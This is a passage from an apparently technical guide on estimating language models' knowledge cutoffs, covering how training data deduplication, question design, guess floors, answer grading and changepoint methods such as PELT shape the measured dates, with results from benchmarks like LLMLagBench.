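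Deduplication can also remove repeats that a developer added on purpose. The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times to give it more weight. Pythia fits the March 2020 versions of the articles clearly better than any others. A second set of Pythia models, trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, has no such sharp best fit, and its effective cutoff is earlier. Without the repeats, the older copies from the web crawl had more influence.

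This comparison is better evidence of a cause than the matching dates in RedPajama, because only the data processing differed. The experiment is imperfect because deduplication also changed the rest of the corpus.

A third problem arises when a page changes only slightly. Suppose a club elects a new chair and changes one name on a long web page. A program that removes near-copies may delete either the old version or the new one. If it deletes the new one, the new chair's name disappears from the training data. For this reason, *TiC-LM* by default removed near-copies only within each month's crawl, not across months.

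### Differences between subjects, countries and languages

Old text does more harm in subjects that change quickly. In *TiC-LM*, mixing older crawls into each month's training helped the models predict mathematics answers and the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from 1995. It hurt their predictions of programming answers on Stack Overflow and of the documentation of PyTorch, a library from 2016.

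Widely discussed changes can reach a model quickly, even in a specialized subject. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested models on 363 questions about changes in COVID-19 treatment guidelines between August 2021 and June 2023. GPT-4o, which has a declared cutoff of October 2023, was among the models that scored over 90%, though some of the advice had probably changed well before June 2023.

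Lower scores on recent questions can reflect the questions' subjects rather than their dates. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on French trivia and found lower scores on questions about the 2000s to the 2020s than on historical ones. But the recent questions were more often about news and popular culture, which were among the models' weakest categories. Scores on *Puzzling-Bench* showed no steady decline, and six of the nine models did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on older ones. However, the recent group had only 36 puzzles, and solving a puzzle probably depends less on recalling facts than answering trivia does. To measure how quickly knowledge declines before the cutoff, a tester should therefore keep the mix of subjects the same in every month.

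Models' knowledge varies more between countries than between most subjects. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on notable events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and the world as a whole. Even for events before 2023, which all the models' training data should have covered, accuracy was at least 20 points lower for nine countries than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Accuracy rose with a country's GDP (a rank correlation of 0.73) but had little to do with its population.

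These results show how much models know about each country, not when that knowledge ends. Accuracy was stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for those from 2023 to 2025, but the later period includes months after the models' cutoffs, so the results cannot show whether accuracy starts to fall earlier for poorer countries. The document counts suggest that it might, because by the formula above, an event that will eventually have 30 documents has only about five after a month.

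The language of the question can matter too. Almeida and colleagues also asked questions in the local language for 16 countries, and for 10 of them the average difference from English was less than three points. Accuracy dropped sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. Refusals can cause part of such a drop. Qwen2-72B did worse outside English largely because it declined more questions.

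Models can retrieve some local facts more easily in the local language. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, found that models often did better in the original language than in English, even though their English was generally stronger. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), all four frontier models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions in the original language, while 18 of 20 open-weight models did better in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* also found that the facts models missed in both languages were concentrated in particular countries. A tester should therefore ask about a regional event in both languages before concluding that a model does not know about it.

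## Writing questions about dated events

A dated-event question has an answer that nobody could have known before a specific date. Many questions about recent news don't qualify, because a well-informed person could have answered them months earlier. Pęzik and colleagues' examples for LLMLagBench are good to learn from because they include both accepted and rejected questions.

### Choosing sources

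Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. A language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, wrote 8,415 candidate questions from the stories they selected. The researchers checked every candidate by hand and kept 1,713, about one in five, or roughly seven questions per week of news.

The questions in LLMLagBench come from 11 British and American news outlets, and two of them, the Independent and the Daily Mail, supplied just over half of the final set. The benchmark therefore measures knowledge of English-language news. Pęzik and colleagues plan versions based on regional news, starting with Poland.

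Shankar took his events from Wikipedia pages such as "2025 in the United States", where editors have already selected and dated notable events. This saves work, but a model's score may depend on which copies of those pages were in its training data, as well as on how much news the data included.

Databases also supply dated facts, though the dates need checking. For *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) took facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They found that its dates for athletes were often wrong, for example when a football player was on loan, and corrected them with career records from a sports statistics site.

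### Dating the answer

Each question should be labeled with the earliest date someone could have learned the answer, which can differ from the date of the event. Queen Elizabeth II's funeral took place on 19 September 2022, but Buckingham Palace had announced the date nine days earlier. The gap can also be several years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* includes the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics among its recurring facts. The organizers chose the hosts for both 2024 and 2028 in 2017, so a model with no data after 2018 could name them.

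An answer can also become known long after the event. Pęzik and colleagues accepted a question about what Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 census. They dated the question to January 2022, when the census records became public.

If a question is dated too late or too early, a model's knowledge can seem to end later or earlier than it does. The LLMLagBench paper gives two dates, April 2024 and April 2022, for a sample question about a performance at the 2022 Grammy Awards. This is probably a typing error, but if the test used the later date, a model that knew nothing after 2023 could have appeared to know about 2024.

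The dates on news articles are not always reliable. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) collected 17.4 million articles crawled between June 2024 and September 2025, whose stated publication dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. It used the crawl time instead. The crawl time proves that an article existed by then, but the news in it may be older, so a question writer should also search for earlier reports. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) warns that articles found through a search engine may have been updated after the date shown, and uses fixed monthly news snapshots instead.

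Statistical agencies revise published inflation and employment data, and data providers adjust old share prices after a stock split. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* therefore scores answers against the values first published and reverses the adjustments for stock splits.

### Removing predictable questions

The table shows some of the sample questions from Pęzik and colleagues, none of which is in the final set. They rejected questions that people could answer from general knowledge, questions about scheduled events, and questions with other flaws. They did not say why they rejected each question, so the last column gives the likely reason.

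| Question | Decision | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| When did Disney announce Bob Iger's return as chief executive? | Accepted | Nothing pointed to 20 November 2022 in advance |
| When was Queen Elizabeth II's state funeral? | Rejected | The palace announced the date beforehand |
| When did Rosh Hashanah begin in 2022? | Rejected | The calendar determines the date |
| What was the score when Andy Murray played Matteo Berrettini at the 2023 Australian Open? | Accepted | A tennis match has many possible scores |
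| Which horse won the 2021 Grand National? | Rejected | The question came from April 2022 news, a year after the race |
| What was Conan Doyle doing, according to the 1921 census? | Accepted | The records became public in January 2022 |
| Which university removed its "Goddess of Democracy" statue on 24 December 2021? | Rejected | People already knew where the statue stood |
| What happened to a Sky News interview with the politician Nadine Dorries in July 2022? | Accepted | Nobody could foresee that a man's shouting would force it off the air |

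The Grand National question has an unpredictable answer but the wrong date. A tester could keep it by moving it to April 2021.

Some of the accepted questions are also partly guessable. Conan Doyle was a famous believer in spirits, so a model might correctly guess that he was holding a séance. Asking what "happened to" an interview implies that something went wrong, so a model might get partial credit for guessing that it was interrupted.

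A model that guesses the winner of a contest between two players will be right about half the time. Asking for the score, as in the Murray question, makes a lucky guess much less likely.

Many numbers and policies change little from month to month, so a model can often answer correctly by repeating the last value it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, choosing the option closest to the previous month's value answers 47% of the numerical questions correctly. The US Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged in 78% of the months covered. Of the numerical questions, the paper therefore counts only those on which repeating the old value fails. For the Federal Reserve, it averages the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged rates, so always answering "unchanged" scores only one third.

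The wrong options were also chosen to be close to the correct value. For US inflation in June 2023, the options were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, about one typical monthly change apart. The correct value, 3.0%, was the second lowest, but its position varies at random between questions, so a model gains nothing by always choosing a middle value.

The wording of a question can reveal the answer even if the event was unpredictable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites a news question, generated by Dai and colleagues, about whether a recall of apple juice would expand to 133,500 cases. A question writer would be unlikely to choose that number unless it had appeared in the news, so "yes" is a good guess. Dai and colleagues' procedure asks for one "yes" question and one "no" question from each article, which balances the two answers but does not remove clues like this.

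To find out how much the wording gives away, *Pitfalls* trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on some of the earlier questions and their answers. It then answered up to 80% of later four-option questions correctly, although its original training data ended before the events. On a new set written with a newer model and better instructions, it still reached 55%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

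These figures probably overstate how much the wording helps most models, because DeBERTa had been trained on similar questions. But the test is an easy way to find a badly worded set of questions.

Automatic filters miss some predictable questions. Dai and colleagues had a language model score each question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including whether its answer was obvious or available before publication, and kept those with at least 13 of 14 points. One of their examples still asks how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross, which astronomers could have calculated decades earlier. People find these judgments hard too. When four people applied the same criteria to 60 questions, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Testers who select questions by hand should therefore have at least two people judge each one and discard those they disagree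 about.

### Keeping the months comparable

If later months contain harder questions, a model's score falls even if it knows just as much about those months. Zhu and colleagues found that difficulty varied by subject. On average, the models they tested correctly answered about 80% of questions about heads of state, 56% about people in company roles, 43% about athletes' teams and 26% about other organizations.

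Suppose one month has ten questions about heads of state and ten about athletes. At these rates, the expected score is 61.5%. If the next month has five about heads of state and fifteen about athletes, the expected score is about 52%, a drop of nine points caused only by the mix of questions. Testers should keep the number of questions per subject and country the same each month. They should also match the events' prominence, for example by the number of outlets that covered each one in its first week. Counting all later coverage would favor older events.

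Even a hand-picked set of questions can be uneven from month to month. On Pęzik and colleagues' LLMLagBench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 1.69 out of 2 for July 2021, 1.14 for August and 1.61 for September. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 show the same dip. August 2021 is years before any of these models' cutoffs, so the questions for that month must be harder, or their subjects less well covered.

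Small monthly samples make such variation more likely. With 30 questions a month scored right or wrong, about as many as LLMLagBench has, a model that knows half the answers will usually score between 32% and 68%. With 200 a month, as in Li and colleagues' test of GPT-6 Astra, it will usually score between 43% and 57%.

The phrasing should also stay the same. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did better when a question gave the full period in which someone held a post than when it gave a single day. They asked each question in three wordings and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of any one phrasing.

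### Choosing an answer format

Each format makes some parts of the test easier and others harder.

| Format | Example | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers | LLMLagBench | Lucky guesses are rare | Needs a grader, and models can decline |
| Multiple choice | Shankar's daily quiz | Automatic scoring, and the model has to answer | The options can give clues |
| Numerical series | CutoffBench | A steady supply of similar questions with automatic scoring | Trends are guessable, and models forget exact figures |
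| Software versions | LibEvoBench | Exact release dates, and answers a computer can check | Few releases a year, and models confuse versions |
| Recurring facts | "Who is the latest US president?" | The answer itself points to a period | The period may last years |

Open answers test whether a model can recall a fact without help, but they also depend on how willing it is to answer. LLMLagBench prompts models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if necessary. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, while Grok 4 declined about 6% of those about events up to late 2024. Some of Sonnet 4's lower score may therefore reflect caution.

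Multiple choice removes this problem if the model has to pick an option. With the eight options in Shankar's quiz, random guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. But if the wrong options come from other dates and the model recognizes four of them as older events, it can guess among the remaining four, and its chance rises to 25%. A tester can prevent this by taking all eight options from the same few weeks.

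The quiz works poorly for models that do badly on the whole quiz. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, seemed to know about future events. Shankar attributes this to its high error rate overall at a low reasoning setting. If a model scores only slightly above chance on events it should know, its score has little room to fall, and the apparent date of the fall can be far off.

Numerical series are the easiest to extend, since sports leagues and markets constantly produce new data. CutoffBench, a public web tool, uses sports and financial data, marks each answer right or wrong, and looks for the point where the score crosses a threshold. Pęzik and colleagues contrast its narrow range of subjects with their own mix of news.

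The subject of the questions can shift a model's apparent cutoff by years. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021 on questions about US economic data, share prices and interest rates. Its score on news questions did not collapse until September 2023. The model probably learned about major events of 2022 without retaining many exact prices from that year. A low score on numerical questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has no data from a period.

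Software versions have exact release dates. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) contains about 125,000 test items on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The tasks include filling in a missing command and recalling the inputs that a command accepts. To establish the right answers, the researchers installed every version and compared its contents with the official documentation. Using both sources matters because the documentation can be years late. For example, PyTorch had torch.Size from its earliest releases, but the documentation did not list it until July 2024.

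The models' scores on features that had changed were lowest for the newest versions, while scores on unchanged features stayed about the same. Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to the cutoff did not explain the low scores. The models often gave commands that were correct for a different version, and stating the version in the prompt did not help. A wrong answer about a new version may therefore come from confusion with an older version rather than from the end of the model's knowledge. Version tests are more useful as a check on other evidence, which is how Shankar used them for Claude Opus 5.

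Questions about recurring facts don't need to include a date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* uses questions about the latest holder of a post or title and records the years in which each answer would have been correct. A president's name narrows the date only to a term of several years, and a model may give an outdated name even if it has learned the new one.

### Measuring the guess floor

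In a multiple-choice test, the guess floor (the score a model would get without knowing the events) is at least the rate for random guessing, and higher if the model can rule out some options. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, the guess floor. Then:

score = k + (1 − k) × g

k = (score − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose a model scores 55% on four-option questions. If it guesses at random when it doesn't have the answer, its guesses are right 25% of the time, and the score means it answered 40% of the questions without guessing. If sensible guessing succeeds 40% of the time, the same score means it answered only 25% without guessing.

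The best way to measure the floor, the score a model can get without knowing about the events, is to give the same questions to a control model whose training data certainly ended before they happened. A downloadable model released before the first event is a safe choice, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, released in 2025, for questions about 2026. Both models must get the same prompt, answer options and grading, with search turned off.

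The control also has to be good enough to show when a question is guessable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested several small models trained only on text from before a fixed year. On multiple-choice questions, they often picked the first option regardless of the question, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave each option. The models' accuracy was still close to chance both before and after their cutoffs. A stronger model might do much better on the same questions by inference alone. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 1.48 out of 2 on LLMLagBench's questions about events before the point where its score dropped sharply, so it at least does well on older news.

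A control model that declines to answer too often makes the floor for guessing look too low. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2 with a version that other developers had trained further. The further-trained version got full marks on 20 (7.9%) of 252 questions about events after its apparent cutoff, and partial credit on another 10.7%. They attribute the full marks to guessing or grading errors. The original model declined to answer almost every question about 2025 and got none of its 15 attempts right. A tester should therefore choose a control that guesses about as often as the model being tested, or require both models to answer every question.

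The control's data should also end fairly close to the events. A model with data up to 2025 can predict events in early 2026 better than one with data up to 2022, because its data includes more recent prices, office-holders and plans. An old control would lack this advantage and set the floor too low for the months just after the newer model's cutoff.

Testers can also use a control to find questions to remove, but one correct answer isn't enough to justify removing a question. On four-option questions, the control would get a quarter of the fair ones right by luck in a single run. It is safer to repeat each question with the options in a different order and remove only those the control keeps getting right. Testers then need a second control to measure the floor, because the first will score too low on the remaining questions.

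If a model does no better than guessing even on older events, the test can't show where its knowledge ends. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) asked models which way an economic outcome went after a given month. Three small Llama models were right in 43% to 50% of cases, about the same as guessing, so Jia reports no end date for their knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right in 68% of cases.

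### Grading open answers

Open answers vary in wording, so someone has to decide whether each one matches the reference answer. Pęzik and colleagues gave this job to DeepSeek-V3-0324. It awards 0 for no overlap with the reference answer, 1 for some of the main ideas and 2 for all of them. Two people graded the answers to 500 questions independently, and the model's agreement with them was 0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

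kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 88% of answers and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.48 / 0.60, or 0.8. The LLMLagBench values show good agreement, though they may be slightly too high because the researchers adjusted the grader's settings to maximize them.

High overall agreement can hide the grader's errors on recent events, where accuracy matters most. One question asks when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025). Pęzik and colleagues warn that the grader might give a high mark to the answer that he "is still alive as of 2025", because it sounds reasonable. The grader's score on LLMLagBench dropped sharply in July 2024, so its training data probably contained nothing about his death. Such a mistake would make a model appear to know about an event when its answer shows that it doesn't.

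Clear grading instructions can prevent many of these errors. The grader should judge only against the reference answer, give 0 to any answer that denies the event, and require the specific name, date or number. Testers should also read every full-mark answer about events after the model's release, since each must be a guess, a grading error or a sign that the model had access to newer information. There are usually few enough to check by hand.

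Another risk is that a model that both takes a test and grades it will give higher grades to answers like its own. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote LLMLagBench's candidate questions, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. Comparing its grades with those of a model from another developer would show whether it has this bias.

### Keeping the set private and current

If a tester publishes the questions with their answers, web crawls can collect them and later models can learn them directly. Such a model may score well on a period it otherwise knows little about, so its knowledge of the news will seem to extend later than it does. Pęzik and colleagues keep their questions private and test models on request. Outsiders therefore can't check the questions for errors, but the team has published a sample of unused ones, which at least shows how the selection works.

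Even a private set goes out of date. LLMLagBench's questions end in October 2025, so they can't show where knowledge ends for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, whose declared cutoffs are in 2026. Pęzik and colleagues plan to update the benchmark regularly. Dai and colleagues fully automated the process, generating questions from six news articles a day, three chosen at random and three from popular topics.

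New questions should come from the same sources and follow the same rules as the old ones, or a change in difficulty may look like the end of a model's knowledge. In October 2024, Dai and colleagues switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o to write their questions. A drop in scores that month could reflect the switch, which the tester can check by having both models write questions from the same articles.

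## Turning answers into a cutoff date

After grading the answers, a tester can sort them by event date and look for where the score falls. The decline usually spans several months of event dates, so the tester needs a rule for choosing one date in that span as the cutoff, and an estimate of how far chance could have shifted it.

Suppose Plover, an invented model, answers 100 eight-option questions about each month from January to August. A random guess is right 12.5% of the time.

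| Month | Score | Share known, after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| January | 82% | 79% |
| February | 80% | 77% |
| March | 74% | 70% |
| April | 63% | 58% |
| May | 47% | 39% |
| June | 31% | 21% |
| July | 19% | 7% |
| August | 13% | 1% |

### Correcting for guessing

The last column uses the guess-floor formula, (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the score and c is the success rate of guesses. For May, this is (0.47 − 0.125) / 0.875, or 0.39. Of the 100 questions, Plover answered about 39 from knowledge and guessed on the other 61, getting about eight of those right.

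The correction makes tests with different numbers of options comparable. A score of 47% means the model knew 39% of the answers if there were eight options, but only 29% if there were four. The correction can also produce small negative values. A score of 10% on Plover's quiz would give −3%, which only means the guesses were unlucky. Testers should keep such values when they average several months, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

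### The midpoint and the S-curve

Under the midpoint rule, the cutoff is the date when the score is halfway between its level in well-known months and the guess floor. With January as the well-known month, Plover's midpoint is (82% + 12.5%) / 2, or 47.25%. If each score is plotted at the middle of its month, a straight line from April's 63% to May's 47% crosses the midpoint almost exactly in the middle of May. The guessing correction doesn't change this date, because it rescales all the scores in the same way.

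Shankar uses the midpoint because guessing and thin coverage of recent events make it hard to tell where the decline starts and ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* averages accuracy over two quarters at a time and takes the last quarter above the midpoint as the cutoff. For GPT-5, this gives the third quarter of 2024, which matches the declared cutoff of September 2024.

When a rule names a whole month or quarter, a tiny change in the midpoint can change the result. Plover last scores above the midpoint of 47.25% in April. If the tester uses the average of January and February as the starting level, the midpoint drops to 46.75%, and the last month above it is May. Drawing a line between the monthly scores avoids this jump.

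Testers can also set the threshold lower. Jia asked each model 20 times about the outcome of each month and set the cutoff at the last month with a recall rate above 10%. For nine of the 12 models with a usable result, moving the threshold between 5% and 20% changed the date by at most one month. For Kimi K2.6, it changed the date by up to nine months. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* also found that dates became unstable as the threshold approached chance, where a few lucky answers can put a score above the threshold.

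An S-curve uses all the months instead of only the two on either side of the threshold:

score(t) = c + (h − c) / (1 + e^((t − m) / w))

Here h is the upper level, c is the guess floor, m is the date of the midpoint, and w sets how gradual the decline is. Dates are counted in months, with mid-January as 1 and mid-May as 5. The curve that best fits Plover's scores has an upper level of about 84%, a midpoint of 4.9, which is again in mid-May, and a w of about one month. With that w, the middle 80% of the decline takes a little over four months. In a model with the same midpoint and a w of one week, it would take about a month.

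The S-curve is symmetrical, but thin coverage makes knowledge fall slowly at first and then faster. Li and colleagues instead fit a flat upper level, a straight decline and a flat lower level. They report the first month at the lower level, which tends to be later than the midpoint. Their curve for Plover's scores starts to fall after March and reaches the lower level in July, two months after the midpoint.

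### Changepoints and PELT

The method behind LLMLagBench's dates, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), divides the scores into segments and treats each one as flat. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced it for long series with many shifts. With m changepoints, there are m + 1 segments, and PELT finds the division with the lowest total:

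total = cost of segment 1 + … + cost of segment (m + 1) + β × m

The cost of a segment measures how poorly a single level describes its scores. One common choice is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the segment's average. The penalty β is added to the total cost for each changepoint. Without it, the best division would put a changepoint after every month, because a one-month segment has a cost of zero.

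With no changepoint, the total squared error for Plover's scores is 5,359 squared percentage points. A changepoint between April and May lowers it to 894. PELT therefore adds that changepoint if the penalty is less than the difference, 4,465. The table shows the result for four penalties.

| Penalty | Changepoints in Plover's scores |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | None |
| 1,000 | One, between April and May |
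| 300 | Two, between March and April and between May and June |
| 100 | Four, one after each month from March to June |

The same eight scores can give anywhere from zero to four changepoints. A low penalty splits a smooth decline into steps, so a second changepoint does not by itself show a second stage of training.

Killick and colleagues list two standard penalties, the Akaike and Schwarz information criteria. If chance moves each of Plover's monthly scores by about five points, both criteria give a penalty between about 50 and 105, which produces four changepoints. These standard penalties don't remove the problem because they assume sudden shifts, and Plover's decline is gradual.

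PELT finds the best division without trying them all. It moves through the dates in order, stores the lowest total up to each one, and drops any earlier date that can no longer be the last changepoint in the best division. Dropping these dates makes the search faster without making it less accurate. For 1,713 questions, though, speed matters much less than the penalty. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) points out that the user has to choose the penalty beforehand.

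Pęzik and colleagues don't report the penalty or the cost function they used for LLMLagBench, so readers can't tell how large a drop must be to count as a changepoint. They describe the drops as statistically significant, but PELT only checks whether adding a changepoint reduces the total cost by more than the penalty, which is not a significance test.

A tester can avoid relying on one penalty by trying many. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that finds the best changepoints for a range of penalties. For Plover, the single changepoint between April and May is the best answer for every penalty from 563 to 4,465. Readers learn much more when the report gives that range along with the date.

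The next table applies each rule to Plover.

| Rule | Plover's date |
|---|---|
| Last month at the upper level of the three-part curve | March |
| PELT with a penalty of 1,000 | Between April and May |
| Midpoint, by straight line or S-curve | Mid-May |
| Last month with more than 10% known | June |
| First month at the lower level of the three-part curve | July |

The same scores give dates up to four months apart, so two published cutoffs are comparable only if the testers used the same rule to turn scores into a date.

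### How much is luck

The standard error of a score is the typical size of the error that comes from asking only some of the possible questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 questions and a score of 47%, the standard error is five points, so the 95% confidence interval for May's score runs from about 37% to 57%. Plover's score falls by 16 points a month around that time, so an error of five points moves the midpoint by about nine days. Including the error in January's score, the midpoint is mid-May, give or take about three weeks.

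The last month that Plover knows anything about is less certain. Plover certainly knows some of June's events, because its score of 31% is more than five standard errors above chance. Its July score of 19% is 6.5 points above chance, or about two standard errors, since the standard error for a model that only guesses is 3.3 points. A guessing model would do at least this well about 4% of the time. Latest demonstrated knowledge is therefore at least June and possibly July.

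A 4% chance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tester looking for the latest month above chance checks several months, and any of them could pass by luck. If Plover knew nothing about six further months and the tester checked each one by the same standard, the chance of at least one passing would be 22%.

Asking 400 questions about July would settle the matter by reducing the standard error to 1.7 points. A score of 19% would then be almost four standard errors above chance, which a guessing model would reach less than once in a thousand tries. If the earlier July score was luck, the new score would probably be between 9% and 16%.

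The 400 questions must all be different. Asking the same 100 questions four times shows how consistent the answers are, but does not test more facts. Li and colleagues ask each question three times and count the average as one observation.

An accurate guess floor matters much more for latest demonstrated knowledge than for the midpoint. Suppose that a control model gets 17% of July's questions right, which puts the floor above chance. Plover's 19% is then only half a standard error above the floor, and even with 400 questions the gap would be only about one standard error. The test would not show that Plover knows anything about July. The midpoint, however, would move only about four days earlier.

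Plover can also serve as its own control, because its score on months after its release estimates the floor directly. The estimate may be slightly low, because events further from the training data are harder to guess.

The width of the time periods also matters. With 25 questions a week instead of 100 a month, the standard error around the midpoint is ten points, so weekly scores would fluctuate a lot. Two-month periods give steadier scores and still put Plover's midpoint in mid-May, but they average July with August. The combined score of 16% on 200 questions is only 1.5 standard errors above chance, so the hint that Plover knows about July is lost. Fitting the S-curve to the individual answers avoids having to choose a period length.

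PELT can also work on individual answers, as in LLMLagBench. It then gives an exact date, such as 18 November 2024 for Grok 4, but the uncertainty is much larger than a day because there are about seven questions a week.

Resampling gives an interval for the cutoff date produced by any of these rules. The tester draws a new set of questions at random from each month's questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the date. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 90% or 95% of the dates is the interval. It reflects only random variation in which questions were asked. If one month's questions are all harder than usual, every resample has the same flaw, and the interval won't account for it.

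### Single boundaries in LLMLagBench

Grok 4 has one of the clearest boundaries. Its average score on the LLMLagBench leaderboard was 1.71 out of 2 for October 2024, 1.25 for November, 1.00 for December, 0.23 for January 2025 and zero for February. PELT found two changepoints, on 18 November and 1 January, which Pęzik and colleagues treat as one boundary in late 2024. Over the same period, the share of questions that Grok 4 declined rose from 6.5% to 77%. The declared cutoff is November, but the training data probably included at least some text from December, because a model without any would be unlikely to score 1.00 for that month.

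For gpt-oss-120b, the changepoint is in September 2023, about nine months before the declared cutoff of June 2024. The average score fell from 0.72 before it to 0.19 after it, while refusals rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that the model's reliable knowledge ends at the changepoint.

The declared cutoff could still be right, because fitting a single changepoint reduces a gradual decline in scores to one step. On the leaderboard, the model averaged 0.79 for 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. The 2024 score is low, but it is about twice the score for 2025, a year the model cannot have learned much about. One would expect this if some of the training data came from the first half of 2024.

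The leaderboard also gives slightly different dates from the paper. It puts gpt-oss-120b's changepoint in August 2023 instead of September, and gpt-oss-20b's in September instead of July. The models' published weights don't change, so the differences probably come from a new set of answers or from changes to the test. A changepoint can easily be off by a month or two.

Google's Gemma 3 models show that a small model's cutoff is harder to date than a large one's. At its last changepoint, in May 2024, the 27-billion-weight version's score fell from 0.88 to 0.13. The 4-billion-weight version's score fell only from 0.36 to 0.14, in January 2024. Its monthly averages before that date ranged from 0.14 to 0.68, and it scored 0.33 for December 2024, eleven months after the changepoint. A single month's score is therefore weak evidence of what this model knows. PELT can still find the drop because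 there are three years of questions before it and almost two years after it.

The small model also declined only 12.6% of the questions after its changepoint, compared with 46.1% for the large one. More attempts mean more lucky guesses, which raise the scores after the boundary.

PLLuM, the further-trained version of Mistral Small 3.2, shows how large this noise can be. It earned full marks on 20 questions and partial credit on 252 questions after its apparent cutoff. Its average there was about 0.27 out of 2, not far below what the small Gemma model scored on events it should have known. Pęzik and colleagues report that PELT still identified PLLuM's boundary correctly, because isolated successes hardly change the average of a long segment.

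The same successes could badly mislead a tester looking for the latest date a model demonstrably knows about. At PLLuM's rate of 7.9%, luck or grading error would yield an average of about two full marks in a month with 25 questions, and five or more about 4% of the time.

### Results for models from 2026

The copy of the LLMLagBench leaderboard stored in August 2026 contains no models from 2026. Among its newest entries, Gemini 3 Pro has a single changepoint in December 2024, a month before its declared cutoff. Its score fell from 1.57 for November to 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January. The last changepoint for Claude Opus 4.5 is January 2025. The leaderboard lists its cutoff as August 2025, seven months later, which is probably Anthropic's date for all training data. Mistral's large model from December 2025 has no declared cutoff, and its last changepoint is September 2024.

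Li and colleagues report more recent results from their questions about financial facts. They first test whether accuracy declined at all, with a procedure that limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% per model. They fit the three-part curve and resample the questions 1,000 times only after this test.

| Model | Release | Declared cutoff | First month at the lower level | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
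|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | October 2026 | None | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 (January 2025 for some subjects) | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | None | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |
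| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | March 2026 | None | No decline found | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B | February 2026 | None | December 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | None | April 2025 | February to July 2025 |

Astra's date is the most precise. It is consistent with OpenAI's crawl ending in about May 2026, which would make June the first month with almost no training text.

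Sol's June date is less reliable than it looks because it was the latest the procedure could have given. The procedure uses no questions from after a model's release month, which was July for Sol, and requires at least two months at the lower level. When Li and colleagues required three months instead, the date moved by one month, which must have been to May, again the latest possible. Sol's score may therefore still have been falling when the test period ended. Shankar puts the midpoint for the GPT-5.6 family in late February, close to Sol's declared cutoff. The four-month difference probably comes partly from the dating rule and partly from the questions.

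The two larger Qwen3.5 models show why an estimated cutoff date needs an interval. They were released eight days apart, but their estimated cutoffs differ by eight months. Only 38% of the resamples for the 122-billion-parameter model gave a date within a month of its December estimate, and its interval contains the 397-billion-parameter model's entire interval. The results therefore do not show that the two models' knowledge ends at different times.

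Even a precise overall date can hide differences between subjects. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the first month after the drop was March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news and August for economic policy. Li and colleagues found no drop on questions about individual share prices and funds.

Jia found earlier dates with his questions about economic outcomes. GPT-5.5's recall rate was last above 10% in June 2025, six months before its declared cutoff. Claude Sonnet 5's measured date was three months before its reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2026. Of the seven models with both a declared and a measured date, the measured date was earlier for five, the same for one, and a month later for one.

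### Models with no detectable drop

Li and colleagues found no decline for Qwen3.5-4B between January 2023 and March 2026, and only 7% of the resamples produced a cutoff date. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has no changepoint in LLMLagBench, where it refused to answer 87% of the questions and averaged 0.04 out of 2.

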